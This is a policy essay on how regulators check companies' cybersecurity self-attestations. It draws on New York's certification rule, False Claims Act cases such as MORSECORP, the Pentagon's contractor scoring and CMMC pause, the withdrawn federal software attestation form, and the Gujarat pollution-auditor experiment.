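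One of the specified risks is failure to patch systems "in a timely manner". An operator must have a process that minimises this risk so far as reasonably practicable. If Tarnside were Australian, its board might still sign truthfully with the depot router unpatched, provided it could defend six months as timely for a depot. But a checker would know which process to ask for.

The strictness of the framework requirement, due in 2028, depends on which framework an operator chooses. The Essential Eight, a set of measures from Australia's signals intelligence agency, sets deadlines for patching, while NIST's framework leaves much more to the operator's discretion. The boards of two operators with equally vulnerable routers could therefore sign the same report, and it could be true under NIST's framework but false under the Essential Eight.

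The rules handle two other problems more neatly. They deem an operator to have dealt with stolen credentials if it uses phishing-resistant login factors as specified, and with intruders moving between systems if it separates its networks as specified. Operators can follow the specification if they want certainty, or try to justify a different approach if their equipment is unusual.

The Essential Eight also shows how quickly a list can become outdated. Corrs reports that the agency intends to retire it within two years and replace it with a new series, so the benchmark could be gone at about the time operators have to meet it.

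The government estimates that the new rules will cost business A$57.5 million a year, assuming they add 10 per cent to the cost of the old ones. On that estimate, the rules would cover their cost if they prevented one severe electricity disruption about every 22 years. The government concedes that it lacks good evidence on how much each measure reduces the risk, so the calculation doesn't predict whether the rules will achieve this.

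According to the Department of Home Affairs' *Consultation on proposed amendments*, which held public sessions in July 2026, the next proposed reforms should help assess whether operators' arrangements are "implemented and operating as intended". Ideally, a board-approved annual report would have shown this from the start.

### Box-ticking and vagueness

Many people in the field object that lists encourage box-ticking, because operators work on the listed items and stop thinking about the intruder. Pollock (2025), in *Reliance on third-party providers highlighted as major critical infrastructure risk*, reports that CISC itself has called for a move beyond compliance-based models. The worry is reasonable, since a company that has ticked "second login factor" may never ask whether a state can read the login codes it sends by text message.

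Australia's regime was built around plans, and it still led to box-ticking. According to iTnews' *Australia's critical infrastructure security laws "toothless"*, Slay's review found that the regime had produced "documents" rather than demonstrations of "effective risk management". Writing a plan can also be box-ticking, and it often costs less than technical work because a consultant can do it without touching a router.

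A checker can also rarely prove that an operator has breached a vague duty. Coglianese and Lazer warn that inspectors may be unable to enforce imprecise criteria without being arbitrary, and that some inspectors may use the ambiguity in the firm's favour. The FCC itself later complained that its ruling on carriers' security was vague. If the requirement names a specific control, even an operator who is only ticking boxes has to install it, and a checker can find out whether he has.

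Regulators would therefore do better to list controls or measured results for weaknesses that are common, well understood and easy to test, and to require plans only for risks peculiar to each operator. They can also make the plans easier to check by requiring operators to include their own numeric limits. Tarnside would have to state how many days it allows for patching each type of equipment, and its officer would certify how often it met those limits. It could still choose 180 days for a depot router, but the regulator could compare that figure with the 14 days other companies allow and ask why it is longer.

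## Choosing who signs, what the statement says and what a false one costs

Once a regulator has written the requirement, it has to decide who signs the attestation and what that person promises. New York State has plenty of experience with both decisions. Its 2017 cybersecurity rule for banks, insurers and other financial companies has required an annual certification since 2018 and has led to a series of penalties. The state rewrote the certification in 2023, so the two versions can be compared.

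### One filing, two forms

Each company reports on the previous calendar year by 15 April. Under the text the New York Department of Financial Services (2023) adopted, the company chooses between two forms. In a certification, it declares that it "materially complied" with the rule that year. In an acknowledgment, it admits that it did not, identifies every section it failed to meet, describes how far it fell short, and either gives a timetable for repairs or confirms that it has finished them.

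The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer must both sign whichever form the company files. If the company has no chief information security officer, the senior officer responsible for the security programme signs instead. A certification must rest on records good enough to "accurately determine and demonstrate" material compliance. The company keeps those records for five years, along with a list of every system that needed material improvement and what the company did about each one. As at Tarnside, the evidence stays with the company unless the regulator asks for it.

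The signatures cover the whole rule. An officer can be sure that everyone who logs in uses a second factor but unsure whether the yearly risk assessment is good enough, and he still signs one statement about both.

### Why two people sign

At first, the chair of the board or another senior officer could sign alone, as the legal publisher JD Supra explained before the first deadline. When the department consulted on the 2023 changes, one commenter asked it to accept a signature from either the chief executive or the security chief. The department refused, and Levine's *Reading the Fine Print* quotes its reasons: the security chief oversees the programme, and the chief executive is in charge of the business.

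Levine, a lawyer, compares this with Sarbanes-Oxley, the 2002 US law under which a public company's chief executive and finance chief both certify its accounts. He also points out that the department's rule on monitoring transactions and screening for sanctions is less strict, since it lets either the entire board or one senior officer sign.

The department gives its reasons only briefly, but there is a good argument for requiring both signatures. The security chief knows where the gaps are but often can't pay to close them. The chief executive can find the money but may never have heard of the gaps. If the security chief signs alone, the chief executive can blame her, and if he signs alone, he can say that nobody told him. Requiring both signatures also lets either of them block the certification. A security chief who has asked for login tokens three years running can refuse to sign, and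 the chief executive then has to buy the tokens or sign an admission that the company lacks them.

The arrangement is weaker if each signer relies on the other. A chief executive without technical training may sign because the security chief already has, and the security chief may have signed because the chief executive can fire her.

### What each wording exposes the signatory to

Under the old New York rule, a company had to certify that it "is in compliance". According to JD Supra's *Are You Ready for It?*, a company that discovered any gap could not certify, however minor or quickly fixed the gap was. Few companies could honestly sign that. If Tarnside had a 98 per cent chance of keeping each of its sixty controls intact all year, and the controls failed independently, it would have only about a 30 per cent chance of keeping all sixty intact. The rule also favoured careless companies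 over those that looked hard for gaps, because a company that hadn't found its gaps could still sign with a clear conscience.

"Materially complied" is more realistic. The department told commenters that a company that has violated the rule may still be able to certify material compliance (JD Supra), and Levine quotes its assurance that "nowhere does Part 500 require perfect compliance". But the law firm Alston & Bird (2023) warns that a single act can be a material failure. Davis Wright Tremaine's guide *Deadline Approaching* (2025) explains that failing to comply with any section for any 24-hour period counts as a violation. The officers therefore have to judge which violations are material.

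If Tarnside's nine administrator accounts had no second login factor all year and the sample missed them, the chief operating officer's position would depend heavily on the wording of the statement he signed.

| Wording | Is it true? | What he risks |
|---|---|---|
| "Tarnside is in compliance." | No | Being wrong about any one of sixty controls, however small the gap |
| "Tarnside materially complied last year." | It depends what the nine accounts can reach | A later dispute about what was material |
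| "To the best of my knowledge, Tarnside complied." | Yes | Proof that he knew about the accounts after all |
| "Tarnside has a plan for securing administrator accounts." | Yes | Very little, provided the plan exists |

Whether a failure seems "material" can change in hindsight. Suppose the officers decide in the spring that nine accounts out of 212 don't matter much. If an intruder later uses one of the nine to reach the control room, the regulator will probably disagree. A regulator can reduce the uncertainty by defining the term in advance for the controls it cares about most. For example, it might define a material failure to include any administrator account that goes without a second factor for more than seven days.

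Like any bare good-faith test, "to the best of my knowledge" also protects an officer who deliberately avoided asking. The usual remedy is to add a duty of inquiry, so that the officer signs for what they knew after a reasonable search. New York's requirement for supporting records has a similar effect.

Certifying a plan exposes the officer to the least liability. US telephone carriers' annual privacy certification is close to this type, but the officer must also state that the carrier's procedures are adequate to ensure compliance.

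### Certifications that New York found improper

Healthplex, an insurance agent and adjuster, certified its compliance for every year from 2018 to 2021. The New York Department of Financial Services found all four certifications improper, according to the law firm Pillsbury. According to Steptoe's *Three Key Takeaways from the NY DFS Healthplex Settlement*, the department alleged that Healthplex did not require a second login factor to read email on the web after it moved to a new email system in 2021. Healthplex also allegedly had no policy for deleting old email, so the mailbox an intruder entered held more than 100,000 messages, with private details of tens of thousands of people.

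Healthplex then took over four months to report the intrusion, but the rule allows only 72 hours. In August 2025 it agreed to pay $2 million and, according to the National Law Review, had 60 days to hire an outside auditor. The missing login factor dates from 2021, so the earlier certifications were presumably wrong because of the old email.

Residential Mortgage certified in 2020 that it had complied throughout 2019, but an employee had let an intruder read her email by approving a login request she knew she hadn't made. The company blocked the intruder and took no further action, according to Crowell & Moring's *Recent Cyber Incidents Likely to Expose Lacking Substance in Risk Assessments*. It didn't report the intrusion, which the department discovered during a routine examination. The examination also found that the company had never done a comprehensive risk assessment. The company paid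 a penalty. Its security chief had given the certification, according to Jones Day's *New York Department of Financial Services Imposes Penalty and Consent Order* (2021).

"Improper" covers both lies and honest mistakes. Under the 2023 text, the department considers whether a violation was deliberate, reckless or inadvertent when it sets the penalty. Davis Wright Tremaine lists fifteen such factors, only one of which is giving false or misleading information.

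The certifications barely figure in reports of the latest settlements:

- In April 2026 the insurer Delta Dental agreed to pay $2.25 million. Intruders had stolen about 60,000 files through a zero-day flaw in a file transfer tool. Hunton's *Delta Dental Agrees to $2.25 Million Settlement with NYDFS* lists the alleged violations: it kept files too long, reported the theft months late and had no proper written plan for handling incidents.
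- In August 2026 a money transmitter agreed to pay $250,000 after a ransomware attack. According to the National Law Review's *NYDFS Secures $250,000 Cybersecurity Settlement with Money Transmitter*, its risk assessment was inadequate and its rules on updates left out much of the software it used.
- In November 2026 two mortgage companies under common ownership, Rocket Mortgage and Mr. Cooper, agreed to pay $2 million and $4.75 million. Insurance Journal's *New York Fines Rocket Mortgage and Mr. Cooper $6.75M for Cybersecurity Violations* (2026) reports that Rocket missed the 72-hour deadline seven times, in some cases by more than a year. At Mr. Cooper, intruders phoned the help desk, posed as employees and talked it into giving them temporary passwords. The company had also gone almost four years without completing a comprehensive risk assessment.

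Mr. Cooper's case is the most surprising. A gap that long should have appeared in several April filings, as either an admission or a false certification, but the reported violations concern only the missing controls and assessment.

These cases give little evidence that a false certification costs much in itself. Healthplex paid $2 million with four improper certifications, while Delta Dental paid slightly more even though the department alleged none. The companies differ too much for a proper comparison, but the department seems to treat a bad certification as an extra charge once it has found missing controls, usually after a break-in.

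The companies paid these penalties, not the officers who signed. According to Pillsbury, though, the department barred Delta Dental from claiming its penalty from an insurer or deducting it from its taxes.

### When the customer is the federal government

A company that sells to the US government may have to pay much more for a false statement. The False Claims Act penalises anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. For example, a Navy contract might require a supplier to use NIST's security controls. If the supplier knows it lacks them and sends an invoice anyway, the government can argue that the invoice is a false claim, because it implies that the supplier has met the conditions for payment.

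The supplier then owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so an officer can't avoid liability by refusing to read the security team's reports.

The Act also encourages employees to come forward by letting them sue the company on the government's behalf and receive a share of the money recovered, usually between 15 and 30 per cent. The suit stays secret while the Justice Department decides whether to take it over.

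Suppose the Navy paid $10 million for work that was worth $1 million less because the supplier had poor security. The supplier would owe $3 million before the additional penalties, and an engineer with a 20 per cent share would receive $600,000. The $1 million is the hardest figure to establish. If the supplier delivered everything on time and nobody stole the Navy's data, it isn't obvious what the Navy lost, which gives both sides a reason to settle.

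The largest settlement here with a published figure involved Health Net Federal Services, which administered a health programme for military families, and its parent company, Centene. They agreed to pay over $11.25 million to settle allegations that Health Net had falsely certified that it met the contract's security requirements. *$11.25 Million FCA Settlement Underscores Cybersecurity Compliance is a DOJ Priority*, a law firm's account on whistleblower.law, counts it as the ninth settlement of its type in less than four years.

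Smaller contractors pay too. LOGZONE, a logistics contractor in Alabama, agreed in June 2026 to pay $507,144, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*. Alston & Bird report that the government alleged LOGZONE had claimed payment on two Navy contracts between May 2021 and March 2025 without putting the required NIST controls in place. Another contractor, MORSECORP, settled over its self-reported security score.

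Mintz's *Cybersecurity-Related Enforcement Under the False Claims Act in 2025* (2026) describes other settlements with defence contractors and research institutions. Hogan Lovells (2026) count seven in 2025 and say that most of the government's cases begin with whistleblowers. They add that the Justice Department can bring a case without a break-in, because its argument depends on what the contractor promised. This is a large advantage over New York's usual sequence, since an engineer who knows about the nine accounts can report them before anyone exploits them.

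Cybersecurity cases accounted for roughly 1 per cent of the money recovered under the False Claims Act in 2025. The National Law Review puts cybersecurity recoveries that year at more than $50 million. Mayer Brown's *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026) reports over $6.8 billion for all cases in fiscal 2025, a slightly different period, along with a record 1,297 whistleblower suits. Hogan Lovells says the government rarely takes cybersecurity cases to court, so judges have had few chances to decide how bad a security gap must be before an invoice becomes false.

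The Act wouldn't help with Tarnside's attestation. Tarnside sends it to a regulator and isn't asking for federal money, so a false one takes nothing from the Treasury. A state that wanted similar help from employees would have to offer its own reward, perhaps by giving an employee who reports a false certification a share of the penalty.

### Whether personal liability makes companies safer

Sarbanes-Oxley is a long-running but imperfect test of personal liability. Executives have certified company accounts under it for more than twenty years, and a wilfully false certification can bring up to 20 years in prison. But the same law created a new regulator for auditors and required outside auditors to report on many companies' financial controls, so any improvement in the reliability of accounts can't be attributed to personal liability alone.

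A signed statement about accounts is also easier to check than one about security. An outside auditor examines a public company's accounts every year and can compare the cash in the books with the cash in the bank. A security chief has no equivalent way to confirm that no intruder is in the network. Fear of prison might therefore improve a company's accounts more than its security, since an officer can only act on problems that somebody can find.

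New York's penalties don't test personal liability either, since companies paid them. An officer there mostly risks his job and reputation. That may be enough to make him ask questions before signing, but the enforcement cases can't show whether it is, because they include only companies that the department caught. They leave out companies that bought login tokens because a chief executive, worried about signing, asked about them.

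Liability may also make people careful about what they write down. ComplexDiscovery advises federal contractors to treat security plans, assessment scores and compliance records as potential evidence against them. Anyone who follows this advice will hesitate to write "we have known about this since March". A security team might describe the worst gaps only by phone, or a lawyer might ask the testers to soften their report. The advice gives companies a strong motive to do this, though that is weaker evidence than a count of companies that have. The motive resembles the one in Coglianese and Lazer's example of a firm that would rather not plan because a regulator might use what the firm finds. Companies are also less likely to assign someone to fix an unrecorded gap or set a deadline for fixing it.

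New York's five-year records rule, by contrast, gives companies a reason to write their findings down, because a company without written findings can't demonstrate how it determined that it complied. But those findings also show what the officers knew and when. If the department punishes companies with full records more severely than companies with none, lawyers will soon notice and may advise their clients to write less down. The department should treat missing records at least as seriously as an honest record of a gap that the company was already repairing.

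### Making it cheaper to admit a gap

The acknowledgment form is probably the most useful part of the 2023 change, because it gives officers something truthful to sign when their company has security gaps. The old rule had no separate form for admitting them. Now the security chief can ask for the acknowledgment form instead, and the department gets a list of weaknesses with dates for repairing them.

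Davis Wright Tremaine point out that the rule gives no safe harbour to a company that uses the form, so the department can penalise the company for the gaps it admits. Good faith and cooperation may reduce the penalty, but the company can't know by how much before it files.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company has a gap that would normally bring a $2 million penalty, and that a false certification would add $500,000. If the company hides the gap and has a 10 per cent chance of being caught, its expected penalty is $250,000. If it admits the gap, the department knows where to look, and the chance of a penalty might rise to 20 per cent, making the expected penalty $400,000. Hiding the gap is therefore $150,000 cheaper, and it also lets the company put off the cost of repairs.

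Halving the penalty for admitted gaps would reduce the cost of admitting them to $200,000, slightly less than the cost of hiding them, at least before repairs are counted. Better detection would help more. If whistleblowers or surprise checks raised the chance of catching a hidden gap to 20 per cent, the expected penalty for hiding it would be $500,000. These sums may understate how honest the two officers would be, because the company pays the penalty but the officers would be personally signing a false statement.

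A discount for honesty also needs a limit, or companies will admit the same gap every year and never repair it. New York already asks for a repair timetable, so the discount could expire on the date the company chose. If Tarnside promised to secure the nine accounts by June and listed them again the following April, it would face the full penalty.

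## Checking self-assessments of defence contractors and software suppliers

The US defence department asks contractors to report their security as a single score, and its own assessors sometimes recalculate it. In the few cases that become public, outsiders can see how far apart the two scores are. New York's certifications don't allow this comparison, because companies report only whether they materially complied.

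The number measures how well a contractor protects "controlled unclassified information", which isn't secret but still needs safeguarding, such as the drawings for an aircraft part. A contractor that keeps this information on its own network must implement the 110 requirements in SP 800-171, a NIST publication for organisations outside the government.

### How the score works

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *NIST Requirement Notice* reproduces the department's 2020 scoring method. A contractor starts with 110 points and subtracts points for each requirement it hasn't met. It subtracts five if the gap could let an intruder significantly exploit the network or steal protected information, three if the effect would be confined, and one if the effect would be limited or indirect.

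| Points lost | Number of requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42 | Let only authorised users into the system |
| 5, or 3 if partly met | 2 | Require a second login factor |
| 3 | 14 | Encrypt protected information on mobile devices |
| 1 | 51 | Disable accounts that nobody has used for a set period |
| None | 1 | Have a written security plan |

A contractor that met none of the scored requirements would lose 313 points and score −203. The security plan carries no points because the assessment checks the company against it, so a company without a plan can't be scored.

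Calder Gauges, an invented company, makes pressure sensors for the Navy. Its head of security goes through the 110 requirements and finds six gaps.

| Gap | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Calder doesn't scan its systems for known flaws | 5 |
| Staff can plug any USB drive into any computer | 5 |
| Only administrators and remote users need a second login factor | 3 |
| Calder encrypts protected files with a product the government hasn't validated | 3 |
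| Unused accounts stay open | 1 |
| Calder has never rehearsed its response to a break-in | 1 |

Calder loses 18 points for the gaps, so it scores 92. It also needs a written plan of action for closing them. The plan doesn't restore any points, but without one Calder would lose another three and score 89.

Companies with a seemingly good score of 92 could have very different weaknesses. A company that met every requirement except the one about authorised users would score 105, although according to the method this single failure makes the other access controls ineffective. The department's database shows its buyers the total but not the individual deductions.

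The method also lets a company mark itself generously without lying outright. If a control breaks after the company has put it in place, and a repair is under way, the company may treat the gap as a "temporary deficiency" and keep the points. The deficiency has no standard time limit. Calder's head of security might say that the scanner failed in March and a new one is on order, which would raise the score to 97. An assessor who discovered that the old scanner had never covered the factory would take the five points off again.

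Calder then files its score in the Supplier Performance Risk System, a database that the department's buyers consult. The Army Corps notice requires a score no more than three years old but doesn't set a minimum score. The department assigns "low" confidence to any score that a contractor calculates itself. For "medium" confidence, trained government staff read the security plan and look for descriptions that don't meet the requirements. For "high" confidence, they also examine evidence and ask the contractor to demonstrate controls, such as by logging in with a second factor. The contractor has 14 business days to dispute their findings.

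### What outsiders found

The DoD Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, was checking contractors before the scores existed. Its *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019) started with 26 of the 12,075 contractors that had contracts worth at least $1 million. Seventeen dropped out, mostly because their contracts had expired or didn't involve protected information on their own networks. The auditors found deficiencies at all nine that remained, including logins without a second factor, weak passwords and unfixed security flaws. The offices that awarded the contracts had no process for verifying contractors' security measures, and didn't always know which contracts involved protected information.

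A second audit, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022), covered ten academic and research contractors. Five didn't control the use of removable drives, four didn't enforce multifactor authentication or strong passwords, and three were slow to find and fix security flaws. Again, contracting officers hadn't verified compliance. The department had required checks on new contracts since November 2020, so the inspector general asked it to check older contracts too. The department's head of pricing and contracting refused, citing the cost and the need for new rules. The inspector general replied that contracting officers already had the authority.

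Both audits were small, and the first didn't use a statistical sample, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate for the whole industry. They are good evidence that contractors broke a promise nobody was checking, but weaker evidence of how much contractors exaggerate when they have to score their own security.

MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, is the clearest example of exaggeration. According to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, the company filed a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. MORSECORP left the 104 in the database until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena.

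Under the scoring weights, a company that gives itself a score of 104 reports losing six points, which means at most six unmet requirements. A score of −142 means losing 252 points, which takes at least 56 unmet requirements, more than half the list.

MORSECORP admitted these facts, and also that until January 2021 it had no consolidated written security plan for each of the systems concerned. The department's method requires such a plan to calculate a score, so the company could not have calculated one before that month, which is when it filed its score. It paid $4.6 million under the False Claims Act, of which $851,000 went to the whistleblower. Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* identifies him as the company's own head of security.

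The admitted facts don't establish whether the company was lying or badly mistaken when it reported a score of 104 in 2021. The distinction mattered less after July 2022, because the company then knew the score was wrong. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes the settlement as the first based on a contractor's failure to correct its score promptly after an outside assessment produced a lower one. A short grace period for replacing an inaccurate score would make other companies less wary of hiring consultants.

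LOGZONE, the logistics contractor in Alabama, appears to have overstated its score by even more. *A Perfect SPRS Score Turned Into a $507K Settlement*, a podcast from the compliance vendor Summit 7, describes a contractor whose settlement matches LOGZONE's. That contractor reported a perfect 110, but the department's own assessors scored it at −170. Its contracts were worth only $680,000, so the settlement equalled about three-quarters of their value.

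Government investigators pursued both companies, so neither case shows what a typical contractor does. In a survey of 302 defence contractors reported by MeriTalk (2026), the average self-reported score was 51, up from 33 a year earlier but still 59 points short of what their contracts demand. Only 65 per cent of those that had filed a score were extremely or very confident that it was accurate, down from 89 per cent. Scores may be getting more inflated, or contractors may have learned how strictly outsiders mark. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, and a company that sells compliance services paid for it.

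### The certification programme

The department introduced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to address unreliable self-assessment. It revised the programme in 2021 and began a phased rollout in November 2025. Congress has since told the department to extend the programme to AI. CMMC has three levels.

| Level | What the contractor handles | What it must meet | Who assesses it |
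|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary non-public information about a federal contract | Basic safeguards | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | The 110 NIST requirements | The contractor or an accredited outside firm, depending on the contract, every three years |
| 3 | Some of the controlled unclassified information | The 110, plus selected further NIST requirements | The department's own assessors, every three years |

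A senior company official must also affirm every year that the company still complies, so in two years out of three the programme relies on this affirmation, even at the upper levels. Unlike Tarnside's chief operating officer, the official can draw on a recent outside assessment, but still has to find out what has changed since.

The programme limits how long a company can leave known gaps open. At level 2, a contractor that scores at least 88 can receive conditional status and then has 180 days to fix the remaining gaps. Each of these gaps must be worth one point, except for encryption that works but lacks government validation. A few one-point requirements, such as escorting visitors, must be met before the contractor gets conditional status.

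Calder's score of 92 is above the threshold, but Calder would not qualify until it started scanning for flaws, controlled USB drives and gave all staff a second login factor. Those changes would raise its score to 105, and it could deal with the encryption, the unused accounts and the rehearsal during the 180 days. This rule corrects much of the weakness in the total score, because a company can no longer offset a dangerous gap by meeting many easy requirements.

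### Why the department suspended the outside checks

Phase 2 of CMMC, the most important phase, was due to start on 10 November 2026. It would have required contractors bidding for many contracts with protected information to hold a level 2 certificate from an outside firm. On 13 July the Defense Department suspended Phase 2 and the later phases for a 60-day review, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*. Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* explains that contractors must still implement the NIST requirements and assess themselves. The department also promised to carry out some assessments itself.

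On 3 September, a binding instruction directed contracting officers to remove requirements for outside assessment from contracts and bids, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*. By late October, a task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports.

The Pentagon paused its cyber audit rule mainly because of cost. It cited Small Business Administration estimates that each certification costs a small business $593,800 if it needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 if it may assess itself. CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* reports that suppliers had also complained of long waits for auditors, and that some were reconsidering whether to do defence work at all.

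If the two estimates describe similar companies, the outside check adds about $205,000, roughly a third of the total. The other two-thirds pays for things that a self-assessed company also has to do, much of which its contracts already required. So the suspension removes the check but leaves most of the cost. It spares a small supplier that has met the requirements the auditor's bill, but it gives much more help to a supplier that has skipped them.

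The shortage of assessors was an obstacle. Poireault (2026), in *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors*, reports that about 80,000 firms were expected to need an outside assessment. Over three years, that is nearly 27,000 a year, or about five a week for each firm if a hundred assessment firms shared the work equally. Rapidly increasing the number of assessors would also make it harder to vet them. *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting* describes an audit of 11 assessment firms, in which auditors found robust documentation for only 10 of the 12 conditions of authorisation.

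Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, also objected, telling a conference in September that "compliance doesn't equal security" because an assessment is a check at one point in time. She added that the programme didn't deal with the machinery on a production line. More than half of the respondents to the department's consultation favoured a pause and some reform, though many of them would presumably have to pay for the certificates.

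Davies is right about the limits of a single assessment, but a self-assessment against the same 110 requirements has the same limits, and it can stay on file for three years. Her argument supports better requirements or more frequent checks, but it isn't a reason to let contractors assess themselves.

Some buyers may keep requiring outside checks even if the government does not. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports on a survey by Redspin, an assessment company, in which 78 per cent of respondents were still working towards certification or already had it. Among prime contractors, the large firms that pass work to smaller ones, only 23 per cent were relaxing their demands on subcontractors. Redspin has an interest in this result because it sells assessments, but prime contractors also have their own reasons to worry about subcontractors losing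 drawings that belong to them.

The department could also use far fewer assessments to estimate how many contractors inflate their scores. Sending its own assessors to 400 contractors chosen at random would give the share to within about five percentage points. The department could publish the gap between the filed scores and its assessors' scores without naming the companies. Every contractor would face the threat of a visit, but only one in 200 of the 80,000 would receive one, so the department would need to combine the visits with stiff penalties or more visits to riskier companies.

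### The software suppliers' form

Companies that sell software to the US government faced much lighter rules. These began after hackers hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, a software company, and used it to get into federal agencies. A presidential order in May 2021 called for safer development practices, and in September 2022 the White House budget office told agencies to collect attestations from their software suppliers. CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, released the standard form in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*.

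The supplier's chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, signed the form. It covered how the company protected the systems on which it built software, whether it tried in good faith to use trustworthy source code, whether it tracked where components came from, and whether it checked for flaws. A supplier could submit an approved outside assessment instead. An agency could ask for supporting documents, but the mandate included no routine check of what the company had signed.

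An order issued in January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, would have had CISA validate a sample of the forms against evidence and would have added the attestation to federal procurement rules. The Trump administration removed both plans that June. Many in the industry took the removal of the procurement plan as a sign that the form was out of favour, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

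The budget office withdrew the mandate on 23 January 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, the office's director, Vought (2026), called the process "unproven and burdensome" and said that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He added that it distracted agencies from developing requirements to suit their own risks, and that it ignored insecure hardware. Agencies may still use the form, but they must keep an inventory of their software and hardware and develop their own policies for checking that both are secure.

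Not all of the software industry welcomed this. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner writes that SAFECode, the industry body he directs, did not find the attestation especially burdensome and was mainly concerned that the form covered only some of the practices NIST recommends. That counts against Vought's claim about the burden, although Lipner is describing companies with mature security programmes, and a small supplier might have found the form much harder.

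Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts that the change will create more uncertainty for sellers. A supplier that sells to twenty agencies could now receive twenty different sets of questions, which might take longer to answer than one standard form. Vought's approach makes more sense for an agency with unusual risks and enough specialists to write good questions, but agencies without those specialists may ask suppliers for less.

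Sonatype's *OMB Rolled Back the Rules. Security Did Not Get Easier* supports the aim of ending "security theater" but argues that removing paperwork doesn't improve security. Sonatype wants suppliers to provide continuous, automated evidence instead of a form, and as a software vendor it may hope to sell tools for producing that evidence.

Vought's strongest point is that the process was unproven. The government doesn't appear to have published any comparison of what software suppliers signed with what they did, so there is no equivalent of MORSECORP's two scores. His memo doesn't offer any evidence that the form failed, either. CISA's sample could have helped to settle the question, but the administration cancelled it seven months before the memo.

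## Appointing outside auditors and keeping them independent

The company being audited usually picks the outside auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again the next year, so an auditor that reports too many problems may lose a customer. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

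### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor every year to measure what they discharge. Audit teams had to requalify every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (just under $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

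The researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and placed about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
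- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Among plants under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system cut these false readings by about 80 per cent.

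Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new one. The improvement therefore can't have come from honest auditors joining the scheme. This is probably the most useful finding for a regulator, because it suggests that changing how auditors are hired and supervised can improve audits without finding better auditors.

Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as 28 per cent. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group contributed much to this average. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made almost all the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

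The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases above ten times the limit. Plants cleaned up where an accurate report was likely to bring a penalty. An honest security audit would presumably also do little to change behaviour if the regulator ignored most of the audit's findings.

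Because the four parts were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The auditors' readings rose sharply when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors could collect the higher fee and keep inventing numbers if no one re-checked their readings, and those known for leniency would still attract customers if auditors weren't assigned at random.

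Gujarat's regulator approved changes to its audit scheme in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped to fund the study. The changes included random assignment of auditors, a set fee and re-checks by academic auditors. Software now picks the auditor, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) adopted random assignment in national rules but left audit fees to later guidelines. If those guidelines set the fee below the cost of an honest audit, auditors will again have a reason to skip measurements.

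### How far this carries over to security

Accuracy pay should depend only on findings that a second person can repeat. A college can measure a chimney's emissions again ten days later and expect a roughly similar number. In the same way, a second auditor could pull the login settings for Tarnside's 212 administrator accounts, or scan the same internet addresses, and compare the results with the first auditor's. But two honest auditors may disagree about whether a risk assessment is thorough, and cutting one auditor's pay for the disagreement would mostly encourage conventional judgments.

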